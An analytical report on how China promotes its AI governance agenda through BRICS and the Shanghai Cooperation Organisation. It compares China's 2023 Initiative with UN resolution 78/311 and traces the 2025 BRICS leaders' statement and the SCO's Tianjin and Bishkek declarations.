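# China's AI governance agenda in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

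## What China wants and how the two groups take decisions

China seeks support for its approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI) in two groups of mostly non-Western states, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa but has since grown, and its leaders meet once a year. China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the SCO, a Eurasian organisation, in 2001, at first to cooperate on regional security. China, Russia, India and Iran belong to both groups. Both mainly produce joint declarations of political commitments, which all members adopt by consensus, and neither makes law on AI.

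China's requests have changed little since 2023. It wants the United Nations (UN) at the centre of AI governance, and it wants each state to set its own rules for data, networks and AI within its borders, a claim known as digital sovereignty. It asks for equal access to AI technology and for capacity-building, which means helping developing countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and develop AI. It also opposes restrictions on trade in AI technology and any group of states that excludes others. Two documents set out most of this. China wrote the first alone and sponsored the second at the UN, where every member state could object and the final wording was much milder.

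### The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 resolution

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text, a short list of principles, as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Some of the principles, on testing by level of risk, human control, privacy and non-discrimination, could appear in a European or American document. Others are more distinctively Chinese. Under these, suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and "strictly abide by their laws", and nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". All countries, whatever their size or political system, should have equal rights to develop AI, and developers should share it on open-source terms,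 so that others may download, run and adapt it.

China also declares itself against "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It names no country, but the United States had begun restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier. On institutions the wording is cautious: China supports "discussions" at the UN about a body to govern AI, without describing one. (It has since set up a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, which other states may join.)

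The Initiative has no legal force. Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). This gave it a UN document number but did not make it a UN position, because no other state voted on it or signed it.

The second document did go before the other states. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as resolution 78/311, without a vote. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024). China had first held four rounds of consultations with member states, according to Xinhua's *China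 leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The resolution is non-binding, like the American-led one on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that China had co-sponsored that March. Comparing the two documents gives a fair idea of what a sponsor must give up to reach a wide consensus.

| Subject | Initiative (China alone, 2023) | Resolution 78/311 (General Assembly, 2024) |
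|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | Support for discussing an international institution to govern AI | A central UN role in "international development cooperation"; no new institution |
| National control | Suppliers must obey local law; no interference through AI | Help should fit each developing country's needs, policies and priorities |
| Technology restrictions | Opposition to exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | Concern about acts that breach international law; a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
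| Sharing technology | Public access on open-source terms | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms"; open-source AI has benefits and risks |
| Human rights | No mention under that name | Full respect, promotion and protection |
| Military AI | Major countries should be prudent | Outside the resolution's scope |

The resolution's operative verbs are mostly "encourages" and "calls upon". The Assembly gave the Secretary-General one firm task, a report on the difficulties developing countries face, but he had to produce it "within existing resources". Little of the line on technology restrictions remains, and it is vague enough to be read in opposite ways. The United States had just supported this wording when, as Lederer recounts, China's ambassador Fu Cong told reporters that a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips did not foster the inclusive business environment the resolution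 calls for.

### The interests behind the principles

Fu's own explanation was the widening gap between the developed North and the developing South, and the UN's standing as the most inclusive forum for dealing with it. In China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development*, a foreign ministry spokesperson ties the Initiative to Xi's earlier global initiatives on development, security and civilisation. Gao Lin of China's internet regulator discussed its practical uses at a standards meeting in November 2023. According to a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, he said officials should use the Initiative as a guide for technical standards and make it a key part of international exchanges. He also said they should promote it "across various platforms and occasions", a description that fits BRICS and the SCO.

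Outside observers put more weight on rivalry. Bloomberg (2024) described the two UN resolutions as China and the United States "jockeying to write the rules". Chinese scholars sometimes acknowledge this rivalry just as openly. Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists three motives for BRICS members to cooperate on AI: to upgrade their industries, to gain influence over international rules, and to escape technological constraints and "rule monopolies". The complaint about rules concerns the G7, whose rich members began their own AI process in 2023, and the European Union, whose regulations global companies often follow everywhere. For the SCO, *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc* (2025), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, lists a stronger role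 as the group's leader among China's gains from hosting the 2025 summit.

These accounts are largely compatible. Many developing countries do lack computing power and trained people, and a state that offers them help in forums where they are numerous can expect some backing in return. The interests of China and other members diverge more over technology restrictions. China has a large AI industry that foreign controls hold back. Russia and Iran, both under sanctions, have their own reasons to join China in objecting, but a member that buys freely from American suppliers has less reason to.

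### Members, chairs and rules

BRICS has ten undisputed members: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa; Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined in 2024; and Indonesia, which joined in January 2025. Saudi Arabia's status is unclear. BRICS leaders invited it in 2023, but as of June 2026 it had still not formally accepted, according to Sahai's *Managing Divergence* (2026) and SAIIA's *Common Ground* (2026). Its officials do attend meetings, including the February 2026 planning session that NE Herald covered in *India takes charge* (2026). Some counts reach eleven because they include Saudi Arabia, as Brazil did in 2025 and Jiang does. Reuters, in *Saudi Arabia sits on fence over BRICS*, linked the hesitation to Saudi Arabia's talks with Washington on nuclear and technology deals.

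BRICS also has partner countries, a category its leaders endorsed at their 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia (BRICS, 2024). The 2025 declaration names ten: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam (BRICS, 2025). Partners may attend meetings. Neither they nor full members vote, but only full members can block a decision by withholding consent.

A different member chairs BRICS each year, hosts the summit and leads the drafting. Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025 and India in 2026. China is next, and the leaders' New Delhi declaration of September 2026 supports its chairmanship in 2027, according to the Russian news agency РИА Новости in *Страны БРИКС высоко оценили председательство Индии в 2026 году* (2026).

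Very little else about BRICS is fixed. It has no charter and no secretariat. Its working rules are "terms of reference" that the members' negotiators revised in 2021. That year, the leaders called consensus a hallmark of their cooperation (BRICS, 2021). The members have never published the rules, so Dória and de Carvalho (2025), in *Life After Expansion*, had to reconstruct them from interviews with Brazilian officials. They found that any chair may create new working bodies, but that no rule explains how to close or merge them. One mapping exercise counted 184 cooperation mechanisms, or 126 after merging overlaps. BRICS has no central archive and no general system for checking whether members keep their promises, and the websites of past chairs often disappear. The chief exception is the New Development Bank, which the five original members created by treaty in 2014 and which has its own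 evaluation office.

The SCO is a more conventional organisation. It has ten members: China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus. Its founding treaty, the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2002), has been in force since September 2003. The heads of state meet once a year and take the final decisions. The host country's leader chairs the meeting, and members normally take turns hosting in Russian alphabetical order. A permanent secretariat in Beijing supports the organisation's work, drafts proposals and supervises how members carry out decisions. The location is convenient for China, though the charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and the post of secretary-general rotates every three years.

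Article 16 defines consensus in the SCO: a decision passes if no member objects while the body is considering it. Under the same article, a member with reservations can put a separate opinion on the record instead of vetoing the decision. It can also stay out of a particular project, which the others can pursue without it, and join later.

### From a speech to a joint text

If China's president uses a summit speech to propose a joint centre for AI training, the proposal is China's alone, and no other member has to respond.

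A proposal first needs a place on the agenda, and the chair has the most influence at this stage. In BRICS, the officials who negotiate for each leader, known as sherpas, gather views from their ministries and work on the drafts before the summit. India's sherpa presented the chair's priorities to the others in February 2026, seven months before the leaders met. In the SCO, national coordinators do this job. They meet at least three times a year under the host's coordinator, and the foreign ministers usually meet a month before the summit. The chair can give a proposal an early advantage by adopting it as its own, and a proposal it dislikes may go no further.

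Then comes the drafting, where any member can hold up a sentence. Dória and de Carvalho describe what BRICS tends to do next:

- It drops the subject. The 2025 declaration merely recalls members' "national positions" on the war in Ukraine.
- It thins the wording. In the same text China and Russia support the "aspirations" of Brazil and India to a greater role at the UN, which stops short of backing permanent seats on the Security Council.
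- It waits. Leaders asked their finance ministers to consider payments in local currencies in 2023, and two years later they were welcoming a technical report.

Members sometimes fail to agree on any joint text. BRICS foreign ministers couldn't agree on a joint statement in April 2025, reportedly because of the Security Council question. According to Sahai, they failed again in May 2026, and India issued a chair's statement that recorded members' reservations on three Middle East issues. A chair's statement doesn't need consensus, so it doesn't show that the members agree. Leaders can still reach agreement after ministers fail, as they did that September, when they adopted a declaration that El Ciudadano printed as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

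Holding the chair does not guarantee that a country's proposals will be adopted. In 2025 Brazil proposed a task force to modernise BRICS procedures, but the declaration from its own summit only noted "ongoing efforts" and left the matter to later chairs. A member can block a text, but it has to want that more than it minds being isolated. In 2023 Brazil and India had reservations about enlarging BRICS, while China and Russia pressed for it at the highest level. Brazil gave way rather than stand alone, and won the partner category as a compromise.

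A proposal that members accept can take several forms. The easiest is one of the many paragraphs in the summit declaration. If the chair cares enough about the issue, the leaders may adopt a separate statement, as they did on AI governance in July 2025. A separate statement allows more detail and attracts more attention, but it requires the same consensus and has the same legal weight.

A memorandum of understanding, by contrast, covers only the ministries or agencies that sign it, so a reluctant member can decline to sign. BRICS working groups often draft their own memoranda.

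The training centre would probably need a working body, with a founding paper agreed by the participants. The paper for the BRICS working group on intelligent manufacturing and robotics is typical. The group reports once a year to the industry ministers through an advisory group, and any change to its mandate requires consensus. The country chairing BRICS also chairs the group, so how active the group is depends on that country. Dória and de Carvalho note that initiatives often lose momentum when the chair changes. In the SCO, ministries can set up expert groups by agreement among themselves. Creating a new permanent organ is a much bigger step because the heads of state must agree on a protocol to the charter, which the members must then ratify.

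### What the texts cannot do

Lawyers call declarations, statements and memoranda of this kind "soft law", meaning norms without binding legal force. Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, find that BRICS's emerging approach to AI works mainly through such norms. They see no attempt to build a regulator above the states. In their reading, members aim to align their principles so that they can act together elsewhere, and each government is free to interpret those principles in its own way. A paragraph that ten governments have accepted helps them act together because their diplomats can quote it in the next UN negotiation.

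None of these texts can oblige a company to test a model, open its data centre to inspectors or pay a fine. Nor can they make a government share chips or money unless it separately agrees to. The SCO is based on a treaty, but its members carry out decisions under their own national law and settle disputes about the charter through talks, with no court to turn to. The charter lets the heads of state suspend or expel a member that persistently breaks its treaty obligations, but it provides no remedy against a firm that releases an unsafe system. For a principle in a declaration to bind such a firm, a member state has to write it into its own law and enforce it.

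## BRICS from the AI study group to the 2025 leaders' statement

China last chaired BRICS in 2022, the year before it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative. The group still had five members, and its leaders gave AI one paragraph in their Beijing Declaration. They supported technical cooperation and information exchange on AI, and listed concerns including privacy, manipulation, bias, employment and "singularity", the idea that machines might improve themselves beyond human control. They wrote that members should compare their policies and work towards "a common governance approach" to ethical and responsible use. Very little of the paragraph resembles what China asks for now, and it contains nothing about the UN, sovereignty or access to technology.

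In the declaration, the leaders also encouraged the BRICS Institute of Future Networks to draw up working plans "at an early date". The Institute comes under the members' communications ministers and consists of national branches with a shared Council. A year later, Xi Jinping named it as the body to host joint work on AI.

### The study group

In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2023) told the Johannesburg summit on 23 August that BRICS countries "have agreed to launch" an AI study group within the Institute. He again gave the timing as "at an early date". He wanted members to use the group to exchange information, and he called on them to develop governance frameworks and standards together.

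In his speech, Xi spoke of the study group as still to come, but some outlets treated the speech as its founding. Analytics Drift's *BRICS Alliance Announces a Study Committee Dedicated to AI*, for example, described the committee as "officially constituted". The leaders' joint text, BRICS's *Johannesburg II Declaration* (2023), does not support that earlier date. Its 94 paragraphs do not mention AI, the Institute or the group, although they do mention new working groups on nuclear medicine and sport.

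Xi was probably publicising an idea that the communications ministers had already accepted at their own level. Jiang traces the group to declarations from their sixth and seventh meetings, and the seventh took place before the Beijing Declaration of June 2022, which cites it.

The AI study group's actual founding is hard to date. The BRICS communications ministers met in Russia in September 2024, thirteen months after Xi's speech, and referred in one paragraph of their declaration to the "established" study group on AI. In a later paragraph they recalled a decision to create four study groups, on AI, next-generation communications, the industrial internet and electromagnetic radiation. The terms of reference were still in draft, and the ministers encouraged the groups to "start work immediately".

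In Brasília in June 2025, the BRICS communications ministers welcomed the adoption of the AI study group's terms of reference and the nomination of chairs and vice-chairs, whom they did not name. In August 2026 the Institute's Council met in Pune, India, and reviewed updates from all four study groups, according to Outlook Business' *AI digital ecosystem integration discussed at BRICS working group meeting in Pune* (2026), so some work is under way. However, outsiders can find no list of the AI group's members, no dated meeting of the group itself and no report under its name.

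The Institute's China branch is much more visible than the group, and its work is easily mistaken for the group's. It ran a workshop at the 2025 summit of AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency. According to AI for Good's *Global AI convergence in action* (2025), the branch's staff presented drone software, a platform for open-source models and a system that captures human movement with a smartphone. Chinese companies showed a pet robot and an assistant for cars. These projects belong to one national branch and its guests, so they are not evidence of whether BRICS governments are studying AI together.

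### The centre in Shanghai

By Jiang's account, China launched the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center on 19 July 2024, before the AI study group had got going. In their September 2024 declaration, the BRICS communications ministers only "note" China's initiative and its invitation to interested parties from other members, although the center's name suggests a joint institution. They used the same wording for Russia's plan for an AI alliance of private companies. Noting a proposal is about the weakest acknowledgement diplomats can give it, and it commits nobody to join or pay.

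The centre's profile on a UN industrial development platform describes its mission as knowledge exchange, joint research and capacity-building for "our member countries" (UNIDO's *China-BRICS AI Development & Cooperation Centre*). Its recorded work is mostly business-oriented. It opened an operations base in Shanghai's Xuhui district on 3 January 2025 and announced an AI exhibition and training programmes, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils initiatives to bolster artificial intelligence* (2025). Jiang adds that it used the opening ceremony to start a platform for matching companies with partners, transferring technology and training people.

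That July the centre produced Navigator, an AI agent that advises on strategy in foreign markets. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) calls it the centre's "first achievement". The centre also gained a committee of enterprises and a guidance framework for AI firms going abroad. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said that companies entering international markets need a database. The most obvious customers for all this are Chinese companies with products to export, though it may also be useful to a start-up in Brazil or Ethiopia. Evidence of joint research or completed training courses is much harder to find.

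### From Kazan to Rio

BRICS moved faster on principles. In the same September 2024 declaration, the BRICS communications ministers affirmed the right of all countries to develop and use AI "on an equal basis", wording very close to that of China's Initiative. A month later, at the Kazan summit, the leaders backed deeper cooperation through the Institute and a key role for the UN in governing AI, as Jiang recounts. Two of China's main requests were already in BRICS texts when Brazil took over the chair in 2025.

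Brazil had its own reasons to take up AI. A Brazilian ambassador told the BRICS website that AI was one of the presidency's top priorities and that Brazil wanted development to be "central to the AI discussion", beyond questions of security and privacy. The foreign ministers produced wording on AI in April. CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration* (2025), from a civil-society project on digital policy, describes it as a signed declaration. However, the ministers failed to agree on a joint statement at that meeting, so the wording may have had a lower status. Its main points, a UN-led framework and respect for national rules and sovereignty, are also in the text that the leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July.

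The BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence was the first text that BRICS leaders had devoted entirely to AI. It is a set of "guidelines" that "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", so it does not cover autonomous weapons or AI in military command. The leaders also put a shorter passage on AI into the main summit declaration, which TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* quoted.

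### The clauses that match China's requests

The leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and wrote that fragmentation and duplication of governance efforts "must be avoided at all costs". This gave China more than it got from the UN General Assembly, which had accepted a central UN role only in development cooperation. The leaders added that regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks have "complementary roles". Without that qualification, their own guidelines and China's organisation, WAICO, would have looked like duplication.

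On digital sovereignty, the leaders supported every country's right to make its own rules for AI within its jurisdiction, to build up its own research and to pursue "technological autonomy". This is China's position in substance, but the statement leaves out the Initiative's demand that foreign suppliers strictly obey local law and its ban on using AI to interfere in another state's social order. The nearest equivalent to that ban is a paragraph on fake text, images and video, which lists "incitement of social unrest" among the dangers. In response, the leaders proposed media education, tools that flag false content, and ethical guidelines and regulations that protect privacy. They also attached a condition to the right to regulate, that countries use it "while upholding fundamental rights".

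The passage on access was softened more, and it drops the Initiative's language on exclusive groups and coercive measures. The leaders wrote that every country has the right to develop and use AI, and that international cooperation should "facilitate access to AI technology and critical components". They wanted to avoid barriers to AI supply chains. Advanced chips are presumably the most important of these components, but the word "chip" doesn't appear. Jiang reports that India is using public money to buy chips from the American company Nvidia, and India could sign the Rio wording without accusing the United States of anything. There is no record of whether India or anyone else asked for the softer version.

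The leaders' statement made fewer changes on open source. The leaders encouraged open-source development and "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", meaning general-purpose models that others can adapt without enormous computing power. Their reasoning concerned safety as well as cost, since outsiders can inspect and audit an open system. But they wanted this done "in line with national policies and priorities", so a government can still favor closed systems or restrict what its researchers release.

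The leaders wanted governments, standards bodies and specialised UN agencies to take part in writing technical standards, and they opposed standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of a market. Xi had complained in Johannesburg of exclusive groups "packaging their own rules as international norms", and the Rio paragraph raises the same grievance more politely. The promise of "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" has counterparts in both the Initiative and most Western documents on AI, so it shows little about anyone's influence.

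The final text does not show who proposed what, and other members had reached similar positions independently, so China should not be credited with every clause that suits it. Sovereignty is the best example. Brazil wrote in BRICS's *Cooperation in Information and Communication Technologies (ICTs) Working Group Issues Note* (2025) that the growing influence of private actors over digital norms "directly affects state sovereignty and human rights". Brazil was objecting to the influence of companies, and it wanted business, universities and civil society to work alongside governments. China's Initiative deals at least as much with interference by other states. The Rio sentence on sovereignty is broad enough to cover both concerns. Next to it, the leaders affirmed the "fundamental and leading role of governments" and promised close cooperation with all the groups Brazil had named.

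### The clauses that go further

The clearest addition is copyright, which China's Initiative does not mention. The leaders called for protection "against unauthorized AI use" and for "fair remuneration mechanisms", which would pay authors and artists when AI developers use their work. They also wanted transparency about what goes into a model and what comes out. If a large member wrote this clause into law, it could become expensive for developers everywhere, including Chinese ones. No available source attributes the clause to Brazil or any other member.

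The leaders' call for "independent audit mechanisms" also goes beyond the Initiative, in which China asked for testing according to level of risk. Independent audits matter for systems that sort job applicants or welfare claims, because developers have little incentive to find their own products biased. The leaders named women, minorities, people with disabilities, children and the elderly among those whom biased systems harm most. They did not say who would appoint the auditors, which systems the auditors would examine or what would happen to a product that failed.

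Brazil's influence is easier to see in the passages on sustainable development, although here too the evidence is matching priorities rather than a drafting record. In its note for the communications working group, Brazil had warned that AI was driving "unprecedented demand for energy and resources" and that electronic waste was growing fast. The leaders wrote that AI's emissions, electronic waste, and use of energy, water and materials should be minimised. Brazil also carried over the term "meaningful connectivity" from its 2024 G20 presidency. The term covers having a connection, its quality and price, and the skills to use it, and the Rio statement makes it a prerequisite for AI in any country.

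Education follows the same pattern. BRICS education ministers had agreed under Brazil's chairmanship that AI should support teachers and never replace them, according to the BRICS website. The leaders added a concern that heavy reliance on AI may affect how people think and make decisions, and asked for training in how to judge AI-generated content. A paragraph on work covers job losses, working conditions and "workers' dignity". None of this conflicts with what China wants, but it makes the statement much broader than a list of Chinese requests. The ambassador's remark about development suggests that Brazil intended this.

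### Artificial general intelligence

Near the end of their statement, the leaders turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Under the heading "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", they wrote that researchers should develop it ethically and that it should be deployed responsibly, so that it helps economies grow, especially in developing countries. They warned that AGI "in the hands of a few actors" could deepen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence".

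This risk is real, and countries without leading AI companies have every reason to raise it. But the leaders raised no other risk in the paragraph. They didn't discuss how developers might lose control of such a system, and they proposed no tests, limits or conditions for a pause. The "singularity" that worried them in 2022, and that their communications ministers mentioned again in 2024, no longer appears. Elsewhere in the statement they mentioned "long-term risks" and human authority over AI, but they didn't say what their governments would do about a dangerously capable model.

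### Reception and follow-up

Chinese state media welcomed the 2025 statement, which the broadcaster CGTN covered under the headline *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025). The word "landmark" is partly justified. In 2022, five leaders agreed on only one paragraph, mostly about cooperation and ethics. Three years later, a larger and more varied group agreed by consensus on several pages, including on copyright and other questions on which governments often disagree.

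The statement contains no binding duties, deadlines or budget. The leaders mentioned multilateral development banks as a way to narrow gaps in infrastructure, but named no bank or sum. The text does not mention the Institute's study group or the Shanghai centre, so it gives neither a task.

A defender could fairly reply that the statement is a negotiating brief, for which broad principles are normal and a budget would be strange. The leaders called it a contribution to "a constructive debate" and tied it to two UN bodies that were not yet working, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. They said BRICS countries would "seek to adopt a common, proactive position" there and promote the guidelines in other international forums. They also invited other developing countries to suggest changes. This defence holds only if members then argue the same case at the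 UN, and "seek to" is a cautious promise to do so.

The leaders' statement also leaves the practical requests unanswered. Of these, poorer members most need better access to computing power, storage, networks and cloud services. In September 2025 the BRICS foreign ministers met on the margins of the UN General Assembly, with India already in the chair, and reaffirmed their commitment to implementing the statement. In May 2026, ten months after the Rio summit, BRICS Policy Center's *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described that infrastructure as "a key area for future cooperation".

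## The SCO's declarations and plans on AI

The SCO's work on AI grew out of its earlier work on communications. Its members formed a working group on information and telecommunication technologies in 2006, agreed on a concept for cooperation on digitalisation in 2019 and issued a leaders' statement on the digital economy in 2020. Since 2021 their communications ministers have met to carry out the concept and the statement. The SCO (2026) credits this arrangement to Uzbekistan.

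SCO leaders adopted the *Astana Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2024) less than nine months after Xi announced China's Initiative. TASS reported that the leaders declared they were ready to work together to prevent risks from AI and to improve its "safety, accountability, reliability, trustworthiness and fairness". That sentence is general enough for almost any government to sign, and it doesn't mention equal access or sovereignty.

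China then chaired the SCO for a year, and AI became a higher priority. A roadmap for carrying out an AI cooperation plan is dated 12 June 2025 in Chengdu, in south-west China. On 1 September the leaders met in Tianjin and issued the summit's main declaration and a separate statement, both of which deal with AI.

### The Tianjin Declaration

All ten members adopted the main declaration, whose official Russian text is the SCO's *Тяньцзиньская декларация Совета глав государств-членов Шанхайской организации сотрудничества* (2025). Its passages on AI are short. The leaders wrote that all countries have "the equal right to develop and utilise artificial intelligence", in the English version in Friends of Socialist China's *Tianjin Declaration advances roadmap for Shanghai Cooperation Organisation*. They presented this right as following from the UN resolution that China sponsored in 2024, but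 it is also one of the main demands of China's own Initiative. They promised to put people first and jointly guard against AI's risks, and added controllability, transparency and inclusiveness to the qualities they had listed in Astana.

The leaders' other commitments on AI vary in strength. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, they "advocate" carrying out the Chengdu roadmap and "welcome" a July 2025 UN resolution on AI and development in Central Asia. They only "note" a proposed Central Asian AI centre in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, and "take note of" a proposed SCO mechanism for AI cooperation. Digital Watch's *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high* lists both proposals as initiatives that the declaration "supports", which overstates the leaders' commitment.

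### A statement by nine members

The separate statement is more detailed, but fewer countries back it. In the official Russian text, the SCO's *Заявление Совета глав государств*, the leaders list the countries they speak for as Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, China, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, without India. The Indian outlet Republic World nevertheless ran the headline *India Pledges Commitment to AI Collaboration At SCO Summit*. India accepted the AI passages in the main declaration, including the equal right to develop AI, but it did not join the statement's commitments described below. The nine leaders did not explain India's absence.

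They said that their countries would:

- support a central role for the UN in decisions on AI, with regard to national priorities and domestic rules;
- cooperate on AI infrastructure, link up their projects and work together on applications if they choose to;
- train specialists, widen links between universities, and share research results and teaching materials;
- promote investment in AI through the SCO Interbank Consortium, a group of banks from member states, and give resources to AI projects on a voluntary basis;
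- bring their development strategies, regulations and technical standards closer together, through a dialogue that respects each state's sovereignty;
- promote mutually beneficial ideas on global AI governance, and keep a balance between development and security.

The SCO text, like the BRICS statement two months earlier, gave China more of what it wanted on the UN's role than the General Assembly had. The proviso about domestic rules protects the other half of China's position by leaving each government free to regulate as it likes, whatever the UN decides.

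The English translation from Geopolitechs differs in meaning from the Russian text in two places. In the English version, members promise that they "will take" these actions, but in the Russian they only intend to. The translation also calls the forum for talks on standards a "dialogue partner mechanism". In the SCO, a dialogue partner is an outside country with a formal link to the organisation, such as Egypt or Turkey, so the phrase sounds like an offer to non-members. The Russian wording means a dialogue between partners, and the sentence does not extend it to outsiders.

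The leaders also welcomed several members' own projects. They named China's action plan for AI capacity-building, the Group of Friends that China started at the UN on the same subject, and Russia's annual AI Journey conference. They also named the Central Asian resolution, which Tajikistan had promoted at the UN, and welcomed other members' initiatives in general terms. This is a common way to build consensus, with each sponsor accepting the others' projects in return for including its own. The welcome for China's plan is therefore weak evidence that Belarus or Iran wants to use it.

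The statement contains no budget, deadline or list of sites. Where money or equipment might change hands, the leaders inserted the word "voluntary".

### The Bishkek documents

Kyrgyzstan chaired the SCO for the next year. Its digital ministry hosted the communications ministers and an AI forum in April 2026, and the ministers discussed AI in public administration and the main sectors of the economy, according to the SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum* (2026). The SCO's deputy secretary-general, Oleg Kopylov, urged members to carry out a digital action plan they had agreed the year before, according to SESEC's *Shanghai Cooperation Organization Advance Digital Infrastructure and AI Cooperation in Kyrgyzstan*.

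The leaders then met in Bishkek and approved 28 documents on 1 September 2026. Three of them matter for AI, besides the summit declaration:

- a memorandum of understanding on AI, which members signed, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026);
- a concept for setting up regional data centres, adding computing power and building an AI industry, described in BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026);
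- a plan for cooperation on international information security in 2026–2028, which appears in the partial list in Kun.uz's *Bishkekdagi SHHT sammiti yakunida 28 ta hujjat imzolandi* (2026).

None of the three texts seems to be public. The official summary of the summit, the SCO's *The 26th Meeting of the Council of Heads of State* (2026), gives the total of 28 but does not name any of them. The computing concept is known mainly from the Belarusian president's press service, which gave the concept's full Russian title to the broadcaster ONT (*По итогам саммита в Бишкеке главы государств*, 2026). IANS's *SCO leaders sign Bishkek Declaration at 26th Summit in Kyrgyzstan* (2026) lists the security plan among the documents the leaders signed, with India's prime minister Narendra Modi present. There is no comparable account for the AI memorandum, and after what happened in Tianjin, it is not safe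 to assume that India signed it.

The computing concept could prove the most useful of the three. Poorer members lack data centres, and a shared one would cost each of them less than building alone. But a regional centre sits in one country, under that country's law, and holds other countries' data. Governments that insist on their own rules for data will have to settle whose police can get a court order for the servers and who may cut off a customer. *Digital transformation of the SCO*, published by Uzbekistan's embassy in Pakistan, lists "competing sovereignties", technological gaps between members and outside political pressure among the obstacles to putting the SCO's digital plans into practice.

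Chinese firms are well placed to equip the centres, whoever hosts them. In Xinhua's *Взаимодействие стран ШОС в сфере цифровизации и интеллектуальных технологий придает большую стабильность* (2026), the Chinese researcher Zhu Shuai says the members' markets are complementary because China leads in computing power and large models, while Central and South Asia need digitalisation and have large populations. Chinese companies have already helped build a 5G network in Kyrgyzstan's main cities. Xinhua also reports the founding in May 2026 of an SCO computing industry union and a joint laboratory for digital applications, but does not say which countries' firms belong to the union or how much computing power they have shared.

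### AI as a security question

The Bishkek Declaration is public, and its official Chinese text, *上海合作组织二十五周年比什凯克宣言*, has two sentences on AI. In the first, SCO leaders say that AI must be safe and responsible in use, and that nobody may misuse it to deliberately harm people's life and health or to damage the sovereignty, security and territorial integrity of states. In the second, they stress the importance of signing the memorandum.

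The Bishkek declaration omits the equal right to develop AI, which the leaders had emphasised in Tianjin. In Tianjin they mentioned Alem.AI, an AI centre in Kazakhstan, alongside technology parks and innovation clusters. In Bishkek they placed the two sentences on AI between a passage on terrorists' use of the internet and one on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI now appears in the declaration, which all ten leaders published, chiefly as a possible threat to the state. This needn't mean that members have lost interest in development, which may well have moved to the memorandum and the computing concept.

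This fits the SCO's origins in security. Its members are committed to fighting "terrorism, separatism and extremism" together, and they call the digital side of this work "international information security". Western governments usually use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting networks and data from intruders. The SCO's term also covers some kinds of content. The threats listed in a 2009 agreement between member governments include information that harms another state's political and social system or its moral and cultural life. Under this definition, an AI system that writes persuasive political messages in Kyrgyz or Farsi would be a security matter even if it never broke into a computer.

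The neighbouring paragraphs of the Bishkek Declaration take the same approach. The leaders uphold "cyber sovereignty", which is digital sovereignty applied to the internet, and say that offering satellite internet in a member's territory without permission violates international telecommunications law. The declaration names no company, but the American network Starlink is the obvious example. The leaders also support a voluntary UN code of conduct on information security and urge states to ratify the UN convention against cybercrime.

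Critics of this tradition worry that a government could use it to justify controlling online content. The Bishkek wording gives them some grounds, because the leaders did not define harm to sovereignty or security or say who decides that it has occurred. The wording is consistent with a ban on AI-made incitement to violence, but also with a rule that chatbots must refuse questions about a disputed border or a jailed opposition leader.

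The members answer that these rules protect states from interference. Their foreign ministers explained this position most fully in a July 2026 statement that the SCO (2026) published in English. They called for an "open, just, inclusive, equal and non-discriminatory digital environment" that respects states' technological sovereignty, citing the UN Charter's principles of sovereign equality and non-interference. In Bishkek, the leaders added that they respect human rights but reject using them as a pretext for meddling in other countries' affairs.

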